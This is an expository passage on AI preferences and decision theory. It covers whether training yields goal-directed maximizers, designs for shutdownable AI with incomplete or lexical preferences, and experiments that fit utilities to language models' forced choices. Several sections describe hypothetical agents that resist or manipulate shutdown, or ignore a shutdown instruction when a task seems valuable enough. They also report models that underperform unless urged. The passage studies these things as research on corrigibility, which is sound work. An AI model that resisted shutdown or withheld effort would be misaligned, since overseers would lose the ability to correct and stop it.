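Consistency alone excluded none of the 8 patterns in the fruit trades, but training can favor one of them. If a grader looks only at how much money is left, refusing all three offers scores highest, and training will discourage the other 7 patterns. However, an agent that likes money and an agent that likes refusing offers get the same score. To tell them apart, the grader could offer two apples for one penny and reward the agent for selling them at a profit. An agent that always refuses would then lose points. More varied training makes a preference for results more likely, but it will always leave out some situations. Bales notes that we might expect an AI to approximate a maximizer only in environments like those it trained in. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that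 could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

An AI might also come to care more about the future as it changes itself or builds successors. One commenter observed that an AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, but one that wants fewer murders has a reason to pass that preference on. Over several generations, preferences about results might outlast preferences about the AI's own acts. But an AI doesn't always gain from making its successor more consistent. Bales describes an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If its successor consistently ranks A above C, the successor will pay to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

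Finally, AI may care about results because people want results. Shah thinks that people will probably build goal-directed systems, and he wants those who argue about AI risk to state this assumption openly. But people also want to be able to switch their systems off, and some researchers think this requires systems whose preferences violate the axioms.

### Designing AI with incomplete preferences

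Thornley has proved that an AI that is both useful and easy to shut down is hard to design within standard decision theory. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

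In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that designers should give up both Completeness and Continuity. Their case against Completeness begins with how developers often train language models, by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who finds the answers incomparable still has to choose, and may choose differently the next day, which makes them look irrational to the AI. In their model, an AI always defers to a fully rational person, but it may not defer to someone who makes mistakes unless it accounts for its own uncertainty about what that person wants. They therefore want an AI that can represent a person as having no preference.

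Benavoli and colleagues' case against Continuity concerns shutdown. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 150. An AI that adds up utilities will ignore the instruction, and however high we set the value of obedience, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the instruction lexical priority, so the AI compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. No task can then justify disobedience. But if the AI applies this priority to probabilities, it will resemble Bales's agent that pays to avoid ever smaller risks. It would abandon any task to reduce the chance of disobeying from one in a billion to one in two billion. Designers would have to prevent this for the AI to be useful.

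Another proposal leaves gaps in an agent's preferences only where they help with shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting 3 coins in four steps to collecting 2 coins in four steps, but has no preference between 3 coins in four steps and 9 coins in eight. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents like this in small grid worlds, where an agent can collect coins and press a button that delays its shutdown. Their reward discouraged the agent from repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and to choose between the available lengths almost evenly.

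These results come from very simple environments, but they show that training doesn't always produce an agent that prefers whichever history has the most coins. We can still fit a utility function to the agents' behaviour by scoring each history on the coins collected as a share of the most that could be collected in that time. But this function rates every mixture of lengths equally, including always delaying shutdown, so it doesn't predict the even split between lengths that Cullen and colleagues trained the agents to produce.

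## What preference experiments on language models test

Researchers can measure a language model's preferences, instead of predicting them from its competence, by asking it to choose between descriptions of the world. If they fix the list of descriptions before asking any questions, the answers can contradict the hypothesis that a utility function on that list explains them.

### Fitting utilities to answers

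In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several later studies have adopted their method. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Some outcomes were things the model itself might do, such as translating legal documents for 3 hours or stopping an attempt to shut it down. For one test, they added outcomes in which the model's own preferences had reversed. As in Jeffrey's theory, almost any proposition can have a utility, provided it can be stated in a sentence.

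Each question offers two outcomes, A and B, and the model must answer with one letter. Its answer may vary, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 10 times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted Thurstonian utilities, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. On this approach, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is the probability that x happens to have the higher utility:

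P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. If both outcomes have σ = 1, the model chooses the one with the higher mean 76% of the time when the means differ by 1, and 92% of the time when they differ by 2. A computer searches for the 500 means and 500 standard deviations that best match the recorded frequencies.

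### What the fit could have excluded

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about 8,965 of them, or 7%, concentrating on outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. They then used the utilities to predict which outcome the model would choose more often in randomly selected pairs that they had left out of the fit. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to random answers.

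| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The last row is less reliable than the others. The paper reports that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models, which doesn't match its own figure for GPT-4o. Choosing by coin toss should produce cycles in 25% of triples.

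If the 8,965 questions link all 500 outcomes, 499 of them are enough to do so. Each of the other 8,466 compares two outcomes that are already linked, so its answer could have conflicted with the rest. A fit with 1,000 adjustable numbers can also match some chance patterns in random data, but matching them doesn't help predict answers about new pairs.

Testing on held-out pairs also shows what we lose by redescribing outcomes. Suppose we label each outcome with the alternative to it, as we did with Herb's shares. There are then 249,500 labelled outcomes, and each appears in only one pair. We can fit the answers to all 8,965 questions perfectly, but we learn nothing about the outcomes in the other 115,785 pairs, so we can only guess the answers for those pairs.

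Even without such labels, a ranking can predict 92% of an agent's choices when many of those choices are random. Suppose an agent follows a strict ranking when two outcomes are more than 40 places apart, and settles each closer comparison with a single coin toss. The closer pairs are 15% of the total, and the ranking predicts half of them correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 92%. Only about 0.9% of triples form a cycle. The agent has coherent preferences between outcomes that are far apart in the ranking, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, but not between neighbouring ones.

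Held-out accuracy was higher for more capable models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was 0.76. Part of this correlation may reflect comprehension, because a model that misunderstands the sentences can't rank them consistently.

### Lotteries and disjunctions

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a fitted utility of −1, the lottery should have a utility of 0 under the expected utility formula. The average error was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. More capable models therefore come closer to the formula, but this result doesn't show that any of them satisfies it.

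Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities with lotteries, whereas the Thurstonian method infers them from how consistently the model chooses. No theorem guarantees that the two methods agree. If they disagree, the model may be violating expected utility, or consistency may be a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers one option to another.

In another test, the lotteries had no stated probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the expected utility over the individual candidates. The error again fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.68). This comes close to testing Jeffrey's desirability axiom, because "a Democrat wins" is equivalent to a disjunction with one proposition for each candidate. But the expected utility depends on each candidate's probability, so a mistake about the model's beliefs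 could look like a violation of the axiom or hide a real one.

Researchers could test the axiom more directly, without needing the probabilities, by asking a model to rank "the parcel arrives on Monday", "the parcel arrives on Tuesday" and "the parcel arrives on Monday or Tuesday". The axiom requires the disjunction to rank between the other two, which permits only two of the six strict rankings. Mazeika and colleagues didn't run this test. Researchers would need to word the propositions carefully, because a model might read "you receive a kayak or a horse" as an offer to choose between them, which is at least as good as getting the better one.

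### Wording, answer order and indifference

A utility function on propositions must give the same value to two sentences that express the same proposition. To test whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini meet this condition, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, renamed the options and put the question after long passages about software. The fitted utilities remained strongly correlated, but there can still be many reversals between neighbouring outcomes when the correlation across a long list is strong.

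The order of the options had a more obvious effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. In both orders, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in doubtful cases. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" or "always B" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out pairs for a wide range of models.

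The improvement is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A model with a slight preference for the car and a stronger habit of answering "A" would behave the same way. So would a model with a preferential gap, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the wedding album. Researchers could test for indifference by adding a dollar to the $3,000, as with the egg, and checking whether the model then chose the money in both orders. Forced choices alone can't reveal a gap, and the analysis treats a gap as a tie.

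One critic suggested estimating a separate utility for being in the favoured position, but later found it plausible that indifference explains the preference for that position. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) randomized the order of the options in 12,500 comparisons between 500 items, and warns that its error estimates don't correct for order effects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoided possible bias from the selection of pairs by asking about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios.

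### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian method treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ordering. How many patterns of answers this rules out depends on the kind of noise assumed. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time.

| Hypothesis | How often the model must choose A over C |
|---|---|
| One ordering, with the same normal noise for every outcome | 78% |
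| One ordering, with the same noise of any kind for every outcome | At least 70% |
| One ordering, with normal noise whose size varies between outcomes | More than 60% |
| Several orderings, with one drawn at random for each answer | At least 30% |
| A separate probability for every pair | Any percentage |

Mazeika and colleagues use the third hypothesis. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses the first, which has half as many parameters as the third and rules out more. The fourth allows the majority answers to form a cycle, just as Bales's company board has cyclic preferences although none of its members do.

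Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the second hypothesis in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models to compare every pair of items in four lists of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the answers departed from the hypothesis by more than sampling error could explain. The departures remained significant when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

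Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the answers. Their test doesn't refute the third hypothesis, because the test assumes that the noise is the same for every item. But in one of their examples, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless this cycle is a sampling error, it rules out any single ordering with independent normal noise, even if the amount of noise differs between items.

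Chawla and colleagues propose the fourth hypothesis, adding that some answers are chosen at random, and find that it often predicts held-out answers better than a single ordering does. For the question about the car, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They suggest that models absorb incompatible values from the millions of people who wrote their training text. However, the effective number was also about 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where only one ranking is correct, so several orderings can reflect unreliable knowledge as well as competing values. The method was also less accurate on artificial data with five orderings than on data with up to four.

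### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. How dangerous this preference is depends on whether it affects anything besides the model's answers to forced choices. Critics objected that forced choices measure what a model says when asked. Mazeika and colleagues replied that behavioural economists commonly use them too, but the same objection applies to studies of people.

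There is some evidence that fitted utilities also predict open-ended answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the forced choices that a simulated citizens' assembly would make, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. But in open-ended answers, the model chose the option with the highest utility less often after training (30.0%) than before (36.6%).

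The study also used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to look for utilities inside the models. For a small Llama model, the probes predicted choices little better than chance. For larger models, they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. This shows that large models contain information about the ranking, but it doesn't show that they use it when they act.

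Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when the outcome at stake has a higher utility for them. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains, such as public policies and lives saved in different countries. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models then entered essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

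| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | How often the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with high utility | Outcome with low utility | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences work as incentives. The plea for effort improved the work, so the models had not been doing their best without it. This weakens one possible defense of the view that the models maximize utility. On that defense, quality is the same in the first row because a maximizer should do its best for any outcome better than nothing, if writing well doesn't lower its utility. A defender would have to add an assumption, such as that effort does lower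 the models' utility or that the models don't believe in the sponsor.

Models' preferences may be more closely linked to other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that these preferences matched the models' donation advice and their refusals, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### Changing the descriptions

All these results depend on a list of descriptions, which may not mean the same thing to every model. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to "cancer has been cured". This is consistent with Jeffrey's theory, in which a proposition the agent is certain of is no better than the status quo. Similarly, "a child somewhere recovers from a terminal illness" is hardly news, since it happens often, whereas "you receive $30" may be a surprise. An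 agent could therefore prefer to hear about the $30 without caring more about money than about children.

A finer list of outcomes can also let a utility function fit choices that previously failed the test. The choices in GPT-OSS 20B's cycle fit a utility function if we distinguish sacrificing someone when the alternative is an old person from sacrificing them when it isn't. That function ranks sacrificing the executive instead of an old person first, sacrificing the old woman second, and sacrificing the athlete instead of an old person third. The choice between the athlete and the executive now involves two other outcomes, so it no longer completes the cycle.

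This redescription leaves the hypothesis testable. Applied to all 50 people, it gives at most 100 outcomes for 1,225 pairs, so the new utilities can fail to predict held-out answers. If they predict better than the old ones, that is evidence that the model responds to the age of the alternative. But if we add another distinction whenever a cycle appears, we may end up with a fully labelled list, which predicts nothing about new pairs.
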